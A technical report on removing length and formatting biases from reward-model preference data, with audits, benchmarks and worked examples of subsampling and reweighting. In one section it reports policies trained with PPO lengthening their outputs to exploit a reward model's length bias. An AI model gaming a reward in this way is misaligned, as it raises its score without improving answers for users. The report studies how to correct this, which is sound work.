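# Reweighting and Rebalancing Preference Data to Remove Surface Biases from Reward Models

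## Preference pairs, reward models and surface features

A reward model is a language model retrained to give any response to a prompt a single numerical score. Developers use the scores to train a second language model, called the policy, or to pick the best of its outputs. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, usually by a human annotator or another language model. In most such datasets, the longer or more heavily formatted response is chosen more often than not, and the trained reward model tends to exaggerate this pattern. One family of remedies keeps the existing responses and changes only which pairs enter training, how much each counts, or which response is labelled chosen.

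Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give a small example of a reward model favoring a longer answer over a correct one. They used an open reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, to score several answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. A 24-word answer that correctly named quantum superposition as the concept at issue scored 4.48. Wrongly replacing superposition with entanglement lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a seven-word closing remark about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

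### How a reward model learns from pairs

The usual training method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns two scores into a probability that the first response beats the second. For a prompt $x$, responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a score $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

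Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the logistic function. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the cat pair were in the training set with the correct answer as the chosen one, and the scores above were Bradley-Terry scores, the score difference would be 4.48 − 4.66 = −0.18. The model would give the correct label a probability of 0.455, for a loss of 0.787, compared with 0.693 at a probability of 0.5. A training step would raise the correct answer's score relative to the other's. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the label's probability, or 0.545 here. Once the correct answer led by 2 points, the loss would be 0.127 and the gradient size 0.12. If a careless annotator had picked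 the longer answer instead, the same scores would give a loss of 0.607, and training would extend the padded answer's existing lead.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change it. It is computed from the two texts and the label, without the reason for the label. A reward model can therefore lower the loss by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses, whether that is accuracy or word count.

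### Surface features and the feature gap

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a feature as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a real number for some interpretable surface attribute. Their examples include sycophancy and hedging, which take some judgement to detect. In this report, the term surface feature covers only properties that a program can measure without judging the content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses five simple measures of this kind: the number of characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers in a response, and the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the query.

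The feature gap of a pair is the feature's value in the chosen response minus its value in the rejected one. For the cat pair, the length gap is −7 words if the correct answer was chosen and +7 words if the padded answer was chosen.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this gap to show how a feature gets into the scores. They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but its loss has the same logistic form. Take a model whose score is a weighted sum of core features $\phi_c$, on which the true preference depends, and spurious features $\phi_s$, on which it does not. The score difference on a pair is then

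$$w_c\,\Delta\phi_c + w_s\,\Delta\phi_s$$

where $\Delta$ marks the gap. The model can pick up a non-zero $w_s$ in two ways. The average spurious gap may differ from zero, as it does when chosen responses are longer on average, and then length predicts the winner directly. Or the spurious gap may rise and fall with the core gap, so that length inherits some of the predictive power of quality. Both are properties of the distribution that the pairs come from, and collecting more pairs from the same source therefore does not help. It also follows that bringing the average length gap to zero deals with the direct route and need not touch the indirect one.

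Surface features are not always spurious. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that longer answers often win because they contain more information.

### From a mild imbalance to strong reliance

The simplest measure of imbalance is length-heuristic agreement, the share of pairs in which the longer response was chosen. At 50%, length does not predict the label. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) computed this share for three datasets, then checked how closely the scores of reward models trained on those datasets correlated with length.

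The WebGPT dataset, published with *WebGPT* (2021), has 19,578 human-labeled comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. Each pair in Stack has two answers to a technical question on a Stack Exchange site, and the answer with more upvotes is the chosen one. RLCD consists of multi-turn dialogues with synthetic labels. A language model wrote both responses in each pair using different prompts. For example, the prompt for the rejected response might tell the model to be unhelpful.

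| Dataset | Length-heuristic agreement | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of length and reward within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The last column shows the correlation between length and score among eight generated responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

Length agrees with the preference label in 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons, only slightly above chance. A model given only which response was longer would minimise its loss on WebGPT by adding ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points, to the longer one's score, which would lower the average loss from 0.693 to 0.687. Yet length accounts for roughly half of the variation in reward scores between responses to the same WebGPT prompt (0.72 squared is 0.52).

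Part of the jump comes from comparing two different quantities. A correlation measures how closely the score tracks length, not how large the length bonus is, so even a small bonus can produce a high correlation if the model has learned little about content. The WebGPT row fits this reading. It has the mildest imbalance and the highest correlation, and the model is only six points more accurate than always picking the longer response. Singhal and colleagues also followed individual pairs through training and found that the model had near zero confidence on most of them. Where it became confident, even wrongly, it was mostly following length.

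Preferred responses are also longer in other datasets, by varying amounts. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an average gap of 2.87 words in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found a gap of 23 words in UltraFeedback and 86 words in comparisons from the AlpacaEval benchmark, both annotated by GPT-4.

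These figures don't prove that the imbalance causes the reliance, but Zhang and colleagues tested that directly. They removed every sample with lists from a version of UltraFeedback, trained a reward model on the rest, and tested it on 200 pairs of responses that were identical except for a list. The version with the list won 51% of the time. They then added a small number of training pairs in which only the chosen response had a list. With 0.14% of such pairs, the win rate rose to 71.5%, and with 0.7%, it rose to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the win rate from 57.5% to 88%. The responses in each added list pair differed mainly in whether they had a list, so a natural imbalance of the same size would probably have less effect. Still, the experiment suggests that even a small skew can matter.

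In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for the same amplification in the widely used Skywork dataset. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On new pairs that differed mainly in jargon, reward models trained on Skywork disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the correlation between a feature's presence and human judgement on such pairs averaged −0.12, while the correlation with a strong reward model's judgement averaged +0.36. However, people favoured lists about as often as the reward models did, so a model's strong preference for a feature is not always a mistake.

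Singhal and colleagues worked with 7-billion-parameter Llama models, and later results are more mixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct one (171 words on average) and a padded correct one (477 words). An unbiased model should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded, but none of the five did. The oldest favoured padding, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, penalised it and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. This is overcorrection, which means removing so much of a feature's influence that the model penalises responses that are rightly longer or more structured.

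### Why it matters for the policy

A modest length bonus in a reward model does more harm when the model is used to train a policy than when it only ranks a fixed set of responses, because the policy produces new responses and training moves it towards whatever raises the score. Zhang and colleagues point out that format is usually easier to change than content. Singhal and colleagues trained policies against the three reward models in the table using PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). Average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared outputs of similar length.

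Removing length from the reward does not by itself improve the policy. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward during training, the responses got shorter, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### Operations on existing pairs

Suppose the cat pair is in a dataset, with the padded, wrong answer labelled as chosen. Someone who wants to fix the dataset without writing anything new has four options.

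Practitioners can balance the data by subsampling. They count the pairs that the longer response won and the pairs that the shorter one won, then randomly discard pairs from the larger group until the two are equal. The cat pair may or may not be kept, since nobody looks at it individually. Singhal and colleagues tried a finer version, with mixed results. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses length-balanced sampling to train the reward models that its data selection depends on.

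Weighting keeps every pair and multiplies each pair's loss by a number called its importance weight. On WebGPT, a weight of 0.90 for pairs that the longer response won and 1.13 for the others would balance the two groups.

They can filter the data, removing the cat pair because a test has indicated that style, not content, decided its label. Or they can relabel the pair, keeping both texts but marking the correct answer as chosen.

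Another approach is to write new pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite rejected responses to show a bias more strongly, then added the results to the training data. Moya and colleagues added ties, which pair a response with a restyled copy of itself and label the pair at random. Such methods can supply comparisons that the dataset lacks, but they require generating text, and the rewriting may accidentally change other features. Reweighting existing pairs avoids both problems, but if a dataset has hardly any pairs in which a short answer is preferred to a long one, reweighting can't add more.

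### Two benchmarks

Checking whether an edit worked takes one test in which style and correctness come apart, and another of general accuracy.

RM-Bench tests reward models for style bias. Liu and colleagues collected prompts in chat, safety, maths and code, each with a correct and an incorrect response. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising the style of a stronger author. GPT-4o then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which are grouped into three splits.

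| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct: detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Style favours the correct answer in the Easy split, is neutral in Normal, and favours the incorrect answer in Hard. Random guessing would score 50% on each split. In 2024, the model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. It scored only 28.4% on Hard maths and 30.7% on Hard code, which suggests that the model relies on style when it cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

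A model can raise its Hard accuracy simply by favouring short answers, so Hard accuracy should be read alongside Easy accuracy. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the best Hard accuracy among the top twenty models, 69.4%, but its Easy accuracy was 57.5%. Overcorrection would produce this reversed order on this benchmark, with Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the test of general accuracy. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. In every domain but ties, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25%. Questions in the ties domain, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. The model does well on these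 if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, without large differences among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

The benchmark does not vary style separately from correctness, so a good score is not evidence that a bias has been removed. The benchmark can still show whether an edit to the data has made the model less accurate elsewhere. How much a lost point matters depends on how the reward model is used. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the answers that the reward model picked from 16 candidates. The relationship was much weaker in PPO training, where reward models that suited the policy produced similarly good policies with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5.

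## Measuring which features predict the label and deciding what to remove

Before dropping or reweighting pairs, practitioners need to know which features predict the label in their dataset, how strongly, and in which pairs. Measuring this takes only the texts, the labels and a small regression. Deciding how much of the correlation to remove is harder, because some of it may come from real differences in quality.

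### One feature at a time

An audit starts by computing the feature gap of every pair, for every feature on the list. For length, the ratio of the two lengths, or the difference of their logarithms, is often a better measure than the raw difference, because fifty extra words are a lot next to a 20-word answer and almost nothing next to a 900-word one.

*BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a bias-adjusted version of DPO, measures how often annotators preferred longer responses and responses with Markdown in MultiPref, where two crowd workers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The paper counts a response as longer only if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Excluding ties, 58.7% of judgements were on pairs with such a gap, and the longer response won 2.7 times as often as the shorter one. In the 26.4% of judgements where only one response used Markdown, that response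 also won 2.7 times as often as the other.

For a yes-or-no feature, the auditor counts the pairs where exactly one response has it. Agreement is the share of those pairs in which annotators chose the response with the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured this for 2,500 Skywork pairs. When only one response had a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time, a much stronger skew than for jargon.

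An average gap can be small because most pairs have small gaps or because large gaps in both directions cancel out, so an auditor has to look at the distribution to know which. The average length gap in HH-RLHF is under three words, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* shows that this is mostly because the responses in each pair are similar in length.

Labels from different sources are also worth auditing separately. Zhang and colleagues compared preferred and unpreferred responses in four datasets and found that human voters and GPT-4 both tended to prefer longer responses, lists, bold text, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4's preference was usually stronger, and only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links. If a dataset contains both human and GPT-4 labels, a pooled figure would not accurately describe either set.

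### The same measure by size of gap

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 preference pairs. An auditor groups them by the difference in length between the two responses and counts how often the longer response won in each group.

| Length gap | Pairs | Longer response wins | Shorter response wins | Length-heuristic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 2,080 | 1,920 | 52% |
| Medium | 4,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 60% |
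| Large | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| All | 10,000 | 6,080 | 3,920 | 60.8% |

The longer response wins 2,160 more pairs than the shorter one. The large-gap group accounts for 1,200 of that surplus, although it makes up only a fifth of the data. The overall figure of 60.8% does not show this concentration.

Agreement rates are noisy when measured on small groups. With 4,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, so 52% agreement is 2.5 standard errors above an even split and probably real. With 400 pairs, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and 52% would be indistinguishable from chance. In a dataset like MultiPref, which has four judgements per comparison, the judgements aren't independent, so the true error is larger than this calculation gives.

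### Separating features that travel together

Responses with lists and headers tend to be long, so a feature can seem to affect the label only because it often occurs with another feature that does. Suppose annotators consider only length and pick the longer response 70% of the time. Suppose also that in 1,000 pairs, exactly one of the two responses has a list, and that this response is the longer one in 800 of them. The response with the list then wins 560 of those 800 pairs and 60 of the other 200. Having a list therefore agrees with the label in 62% of the pairs, although no annotator considered lists.

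A logistic regression on all the gaps together deals with this. The auditor puts the two responses of each pair in random order, computes $d_k$, the value of feature $k$ in the first response minus its value in the second, and fits

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\alpha + \sum_k \beta_k d_k\Big)$$

The order must be random because every label would be the same if the chosen response always came first. If the regression uses the order that annotators saw, the intercept $\alpha$ absorbs any preference for the first response. In the list example, with length coded as +1 or −1, the coefficient is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, for length and zero for lists.

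Apart from the intercept, this is a Bradley-Terry reward model that uses only surface features. Its accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a rough estimate of how accurately a reward model could predict the label from style alone.

The regression assumes that the log-odds of winning rise linearly with the gap in each feature. In the 10,000-pair example, the log-odds are 0.08, 0.41 and 1.39 for small, medium and large length gaps, and whether a line fits them depends on the unit of length. Using a separate term for each of these groups avoids the assumption. If nearly every response with headers is also long, too few pairs separate the two features, so their individual coefficients will be unreliable even when their combined effect is clear.

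Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) ran a regression of this kind in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using PRISM, a late-2023 dataset in which 1,396 people rated several models' answers to their own prompts on a scale of 1 to 100. They entered twelve features together and compared only responses to the same prompt. Length had the largest weight, and an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 5.56 more rating points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. Formatting therefore still had some influence after controlling for length, about a third as much as length had.

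Chen and colleagues also controlled for which model wrote each response, since a better model may happen to be wordier or more sycophantic. This control can change the estimated effect of a feature substantially. In a study reported in Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, people talk to two anonymous models and vote for one. Across 49,383 votes, each standard deviation of extra sycophancy raised the odds of winning by 33%. The increase fell to 12% when the regression included each model's overall strength, so more than half of the apparent effect of sycophancy came from differences between models.

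### Features that nobody listed

A list of features written in advance will miss some, so Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, derive candidate features from the data. They convert each response into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, then learns 32 features from these differences, about four of which are active in a typical pair.

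These features start out unnamed. A language model looks at five pairs with high values of a feature and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model then marks which response fits the description better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. Finally, they run a logistic regression of the label on each feature, controlling for the difference in word count between the two responses.

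On LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, headings, lists and bold text raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points at equal length. Refusing the request lowered it by 31 points. In another dataset, Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered it by 34 points. The raters were mostly of the political centre or left, and Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant, and hardly anyone would have thought to include this feature in a list of biases to check.

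The same feature can also have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Anyone who mixes these sources should first measure the effect in each one separately, because opposite biases can cancel when the data is pooled.

The method misses some of what predicts the label. On average, the 32 features ranked the preferred response correctly with an AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, since embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The features correlate with the label but may not have influenced annotators, though a reward model can learn them either way.

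*UNMASK* (2026) tests narrower patterns and corrects for the number of tests. Without the correction, 95 patterns unrelated to the label would produce about five significant results at the usual 5% threshold. In one set of maths responses, containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" multiplied the odds of being chosen by 22.7, and mismatched parentheses multiplied them by 3.3. In a set testing precise instruction following, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the corrected threshold, but the labels could still depend on a pattern that was not tested.

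### Two worlds with the same table

None of these measurements shows why longer responses win. At least two explanations fit the 10,000-pair example exactly.

In the first scenario, annotators reward padding. The longer response is better in only half of the pairs, regardless of how much longer it is. Annotators notice quality to some extent, but they also favor the longer response, and this preference grows with the difference in length.

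In the second world, annotators judge perfectly and ignore length, but better answers tend to be longer because they contain more of what the user needs.

| Length gap | Padding world: longer is better | Padding world: annotators pick the longer when it is better / worse | Information world: longer is better | Information world: annotators pick the longer when it is better / worse | Longer wins in both worlds |
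|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 82% / 22% | 52% | 100% / 0% | 52% |
| Medium | 50% | 88% / 32% | 60% | 100% / 0% | 60% |
| Large | 50% | 95% / 65% | 80% | 100% / 0% | 80% |

In general, let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the longer response is better. Let $a$ be the probability that annotators pick the longer response when it is better, and $b$ the probability that they pick it when it is worse. Then

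$$P(\text{longer wins}) = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

The audit measures only the left-hand side of the equation, which leaves three unknowns on the right. Collecting more pairs makes the measurement more precise but doesn't narrow down the unknowns. Adding more surface features to the regression doesn't help either, because the missing variable is quality.

The large-gap group should be treated differently in the two worlds. In the padding world, 700 of its 2,000 labels are wrong, because annotators picked a worse, longer response in 650 pairs and a worse, shorter one in 50. In the information world, all 2,000 labels are right, so balancing the group would discard or downweight correct evidence that the longer answer is usually better for these prompts.

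In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the researchers deliberately varied the quality of the outputs, and the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of pairs. People preferred the longer output 66.9% of the time, which could be because it was better, because it was longer, or both. To separate these effects, the researchers had the model write longer versions of weaker outputs, and 12 of the original annotators made 300 further judgements. The researchers nonetheless concluded that their analysis does not isolate length bias from substantive quality. Any such test is difficult partly because a model asked for more words may also add more content.

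Some labels may reflect neither quality nor a preference for length. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases in PRISM where the same person rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such comparisons, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated an identical greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Random labels can hide a bias by pulling agreement towards 50%. If a fifth of the labels in the large-gap group were coin flips, the longer response would have to win 87.5% of the remaining pairs to produce the observed 80%.

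### Which world the evidence favours

Hu and colleagues give the most direct argument for the information world. They propose that the quality a judge perceives in an answer has two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it rises with word count. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt.

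To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval instructions in different ways and then compare the results with its ordinary answers. An answer pasted three times in a row won less than half the time, despite the extra length. Answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones. When GPT-4 was told to cover all relevant aspects, its detailed answers beat its ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

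Crude padding alone did not make answers win, which rules out a simple preference for extra words in this judge but leaves subtler ones possible. The detailed answers were both longer and more informative, so their wins don't show which property mattered. Entropy is also a questionable measure of useful information, since irrelevant text can be unpredictable too. Finally, the judge was GPT-4, and Hu and colleagues show a case where GPT-4 voted for a long answer and people voted for a concise one.

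Bharadwaj and colleagues measured human preferences directly. For each of their five features, they used GPT-4o to rewrite a response so that it had more of the feature, then to rewrite the result to remove the addition. They compared the two rewrites so that both would carry the same traces of editing. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority votes with the choices of four reward models trained on Skywork.

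On average, the model and the human majority disagreed on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was about 15% for lists and above 50% for vagueness and jargon.

The same experiment shows how each feature's correlation with human choices differs between the Skywork training data and pairs edited to change only that feature. If people favour a feature in the training data but not in the edited pairs, it probably accompanied something else they valued. Jargon fits this description, since its correlation was lower in the edited pairs. For lists, the correlation was substantially higher in the edited pairs, so people seem to like lists for their own sake. For length, it was about the same in both, which gives no sign that length was standing in for quality in the Skywork data.

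These comparisons are rough, since the standard error of a correlation with 100 pairs is about 0.1. Bharadwaj and colleagues also note that an isolated feature may be more noticeable than the same feature in ordinary text. They used only single-turn English prompts.

Larger datasets of human judgements give conflicting evidence on whether people prefer longer responses. In PRISM, length had the largest weight of any feature, and people also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. Those responses may have contained more information or merely given an impression of knowledge, and Chen and colleagues had no independent measure of factual content to distinguish the two. In the HUMAINE votes, collected up to June 2026, Prolific found that longer responses were slightly less likely to win. Each standard deviation of extra length multiplied the odds of winning by 0.94, or 0.96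 after accounting for model strength.

A plausible explanation is that typical responses have become longer. The median response in PRISM had 57 words, which often leaves something useful to add, and chatbots in 2026 tend to write much more. The studies also differ in other ways, since PRISM's participants rated single responses and HUMAINE's voted on whole conversations. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to assume that length has the same effect in different datasets. The evidence as a whole suggests a mixture of the two worlds, in proportions that vary with the feature, the annotators and the responses being compared.

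### Choosing a target

Anyone editing the data must choose which correlation the edit should remove. The three main options require different amounts of information.

The simplest target is no overall correlation, meaning that the longer response wins half the time across the whole dataset. This requires only the surface feature and the label. It suits a developer who has good reason to think that annotators were rewarding padding, or who wants a quick first experiment. However, opposite imbalances can offset each other, so the dataset may reach 50% overall while length still strongly predicts the winner for some prompts or some sizes of length gap.

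A stricter target is no correlation between the feature and the label within each prompt type. Suppose the 10,000 pairs consist of 5,000 requests for explanations, where the longer response wins 75% of the time, and 5,000 short factual questions, where it wins 46.6% of the time. The longer response still wins 6,080 pairs in total. A correction that treats all pairs alike would reduce the influence of pairs won by the longer response even on the factual questions, where longer responses already lose slightly more often than they win. Balancing each prompt type separately avoids this.

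The human preference for length does vary between prompts. In PRISM, the weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. But balancing by type also removes more of any legitimate preference for length. If longer explanations really are better, forcing that group to 50% removes that information from the data. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding by Bu and colleagues that length balancing more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. Fine-grained types also produce small groups. With 100 pairs per type, the standard error is 5 points, so some of what the correction removes will be noise.

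The third candidate is no correlation once quality is held fixed. In terms of the earlier formula, the better response should win as often when it is the shorter one as when it is the longer one:

$$a = 1 - b$$

This is the only one of the three that leads to the right action in both worlds. In the information world it already holds, since the better response wins 100% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, so there is nothing to remove. In the padding world it fails badly for large gaps, where the better response wins 95% of the time if it is longer and 35% if it is shorter.

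This check requires a quality label that does not itself depend on length. Labeling a sample may be enough to tell which world is closer to the real data. In the padding world, checking 100 random pairs from the large-gap group would give about 50 on each side, and the 60-point difference would be roughly eight standard errors. For small gaps, the two rates are 82% and 78%, so the difference would reach two standard errors only with about 800 pairs on each side. If only a limited number of pairs can be checked, it is therefore best to choose pairs with large gaps.

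For maths and code, developers can label quality by checking the answer. For other tasks, they can collect separate scores for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from such scores, than in datasets built on a single overall preference, though the datasets also differ in other ways. These scores can still contain the bias they are meant to control for, as the link between length and perceived factuality in PRISM suggests.

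*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tests whether a criterion is just tracking a suspect feature by measuring how well it predicts the label across all the data, then again among items that are alike on that feature. When the criterion actually tracked a planted word, its AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.50. The AUC stayed at 0.59 for one genuine quality criterion and went from 0.62 to 0.63 for another. A developer could test a quality score the same way, by checking whether it still predicts the winner among pairs of responses with almost equal lengths.

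The target can differ between features. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs designed to counter each bias, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For lists, where the models were already close to human preferences, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

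## Subsampling so that shorter or plainer responses win as often

The simplest fix is to drop pairs until the longer response wins half the time, whatever the difference in length. Singhal and colleagues described the version that later papers use as a baseline. The method needs only the lengths and labels, and it doesn't change the training. In most tests it has removed the link between length and reward score but lowered accuracy somewhat. In one case it also produced a clearly better policy.

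### The algorithm

1. For each pair, subtract the number of tokens in the shorter response from the number in the longer one. Pairs of equal length stay in the dataset untouched.
2. Sort the other pairs into bins by this difference. Singhal and colleagues used bins ten tokens wide.
3. In each bin, count the pairs that the longer response won and the pairs that the shorter one won.
4. Drop pairs at random from the larger group until the two counts match.

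A yes-or-no feature, such as whether a response contains a list, needs only one bin, which holds the pairs where exactly one response has the feature. After step 4, the plainer responses in this bin win as often as the formatted ones.

Applied to the 10,000-pair example, with its three sizes of gap as the bins, the algorithm gives:

| Length gap | Longer wins | Shorter wins | Dropped | Remaining | Share kept |
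|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,080 | 1,920 | 160 | 3,840 | 96% |
| Medium | 2,400 | 1,600 | 800 | 3,200 | 80% |
| Large | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | 800 | 40% |
| All | 6,080 | 3,920 | 2,160 | 7,840 | 78.4% |

The share kept follows directly from the length-heuristic agreement. If a bin has $n$ pairs and agreement $p$, the rarer outcome accounts for $n \min(p, 1-p)$ of them. Balancing keeps all of these and an equal number of the others, so the retained share is twice the minority share:

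$$\text{retained share} = 2\min(p,\ 1-p)$$

Subsampling keeps 80% of the pairs in a bin with 60% agreement but only 20% in a bin with 90% agreement, so it removes the largest share of pairs where the bias is strongest. In the example, large-gap pairs fall from 20% of the dataset to 10%, which also reduces the dataset's diversity if those pairs come from particular kinds of prompt.

According to the figures in *BA-DPO*, the longer response in the MultiPref dataset won 2.7 times as often as the shorter one when their lengths clearly differed. The shorter response therefore won 1/3.7, or 27%, of those judgements. Balancing on length would keep 54% of them and drop about 8,300 of the dataset's 30,847 judgements. Balancing on Markdown alone would drop about 12% of the dataset, because fewer judgements involve a difference in Markdown.

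### Why one overall split is not enough

Dropping 2,160 of the 6,080 longer-wins pairs at random, without using bins, also leaves 7,840 pairs and an even split overall. But it keeps the same 64.5% of longer-wins pairs at every gap size, whatever the imbalance there, so the longer response wins 41% of the small-gap pairs, 49% of the medium ones and 72% of the large ones.

The overall split subtracts 0.44 from the log-odds in every bin. This changes 0.08, 0.41 and 1.39 to −0.36, −0.03 and 0.95, so the log-odds still rise just as steeply from small gaps to large ones. If the three sizes of gap average 20, 100 and 300 tokens, the chosen response is 44 tokens longer on average in the original data and still 22 tokens longer after the split, so a reward model can still lower its loss by scoring longer responses higher.

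In this example, balancing within each bin discards no more pairs than balancing overall, because the longer response wins more often in all three bins. It discards more when the longer response wins most pairs in some groups but loses most in others. In the earlier split of these pairs, the longer response wins 75% of the 5,000 requests for explanations and 46.6% of the 5,000 factual questions. Balancing each type separately keeps 2,500 pairs of the first type and 4,660 of the second, for a total of 7,160, which is 680 fewer than balancing overall would keep.

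The width of the bins matters too. In a bin for all gaps above 100 tokens, the longer-wins pairs might have an average gap of 350 tokens and the shorter-wins pairs one of 150. Equal counts would then leave a substantial length advantage. Narrow bins avoid this but lose pairs to chance. Even if length has nothing to do with the label, the two counts in a bin of $n$ pairs will rarely be equal, and balancing drops an expected share of about

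$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

This is 2.5% for a bin of 1,000 pairs and 25% for a bin of ten. A reasonable compromise is to use narrow bins where pairs are plentiful and wider bins for large gaps, which are rare.

### Several features at once

If annotators also like lists for their own sake, responses with lists will still win more than half the time after the data is balanced on length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting for one feature can shift a model's reliance onto others that correlate with it. Their demonstration used a length penalty during policy training, so it doesn't prove that subsampling has the same effect, but it is a good reason to repeat the audit for other features after balancing length. Balancing on length and then on lists doesn't solve the problem, because dropping pairs to balance lists can unbalance length again.

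The safe method is to balance the features jointly. Each pair gets a signed gap for every feature, and the algorithm balances each combination of gaps against its mirror image. For example, pairs where the chosen response is 20 tokens longer and only it has a list must be as common as pairs where the chosen response is 20 tokens shorter and only the rejected one has a list. If length gaps are grouped into three sizes, length has seven possible values: three positive, three negative and zero. A yes-or-no feature has three. The number of matches to balance is the product of these counts, minus one for the combination where every gap is zero, divided by two. Length and one yes-or-no feature therefore require (7 × 3 − 1) / 2 = 10 matches.

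| Features | Combinations | Mirrored cells | Average pairs per cell, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (3 sizes) | 7 | 3 | 3,333 |
| Length, lists | 21 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Length, lists, bold, headers | 189 | 94 | 106 |
| Length (30 sizes), lists, bold, headers | 1,647 | 823 | 12 |

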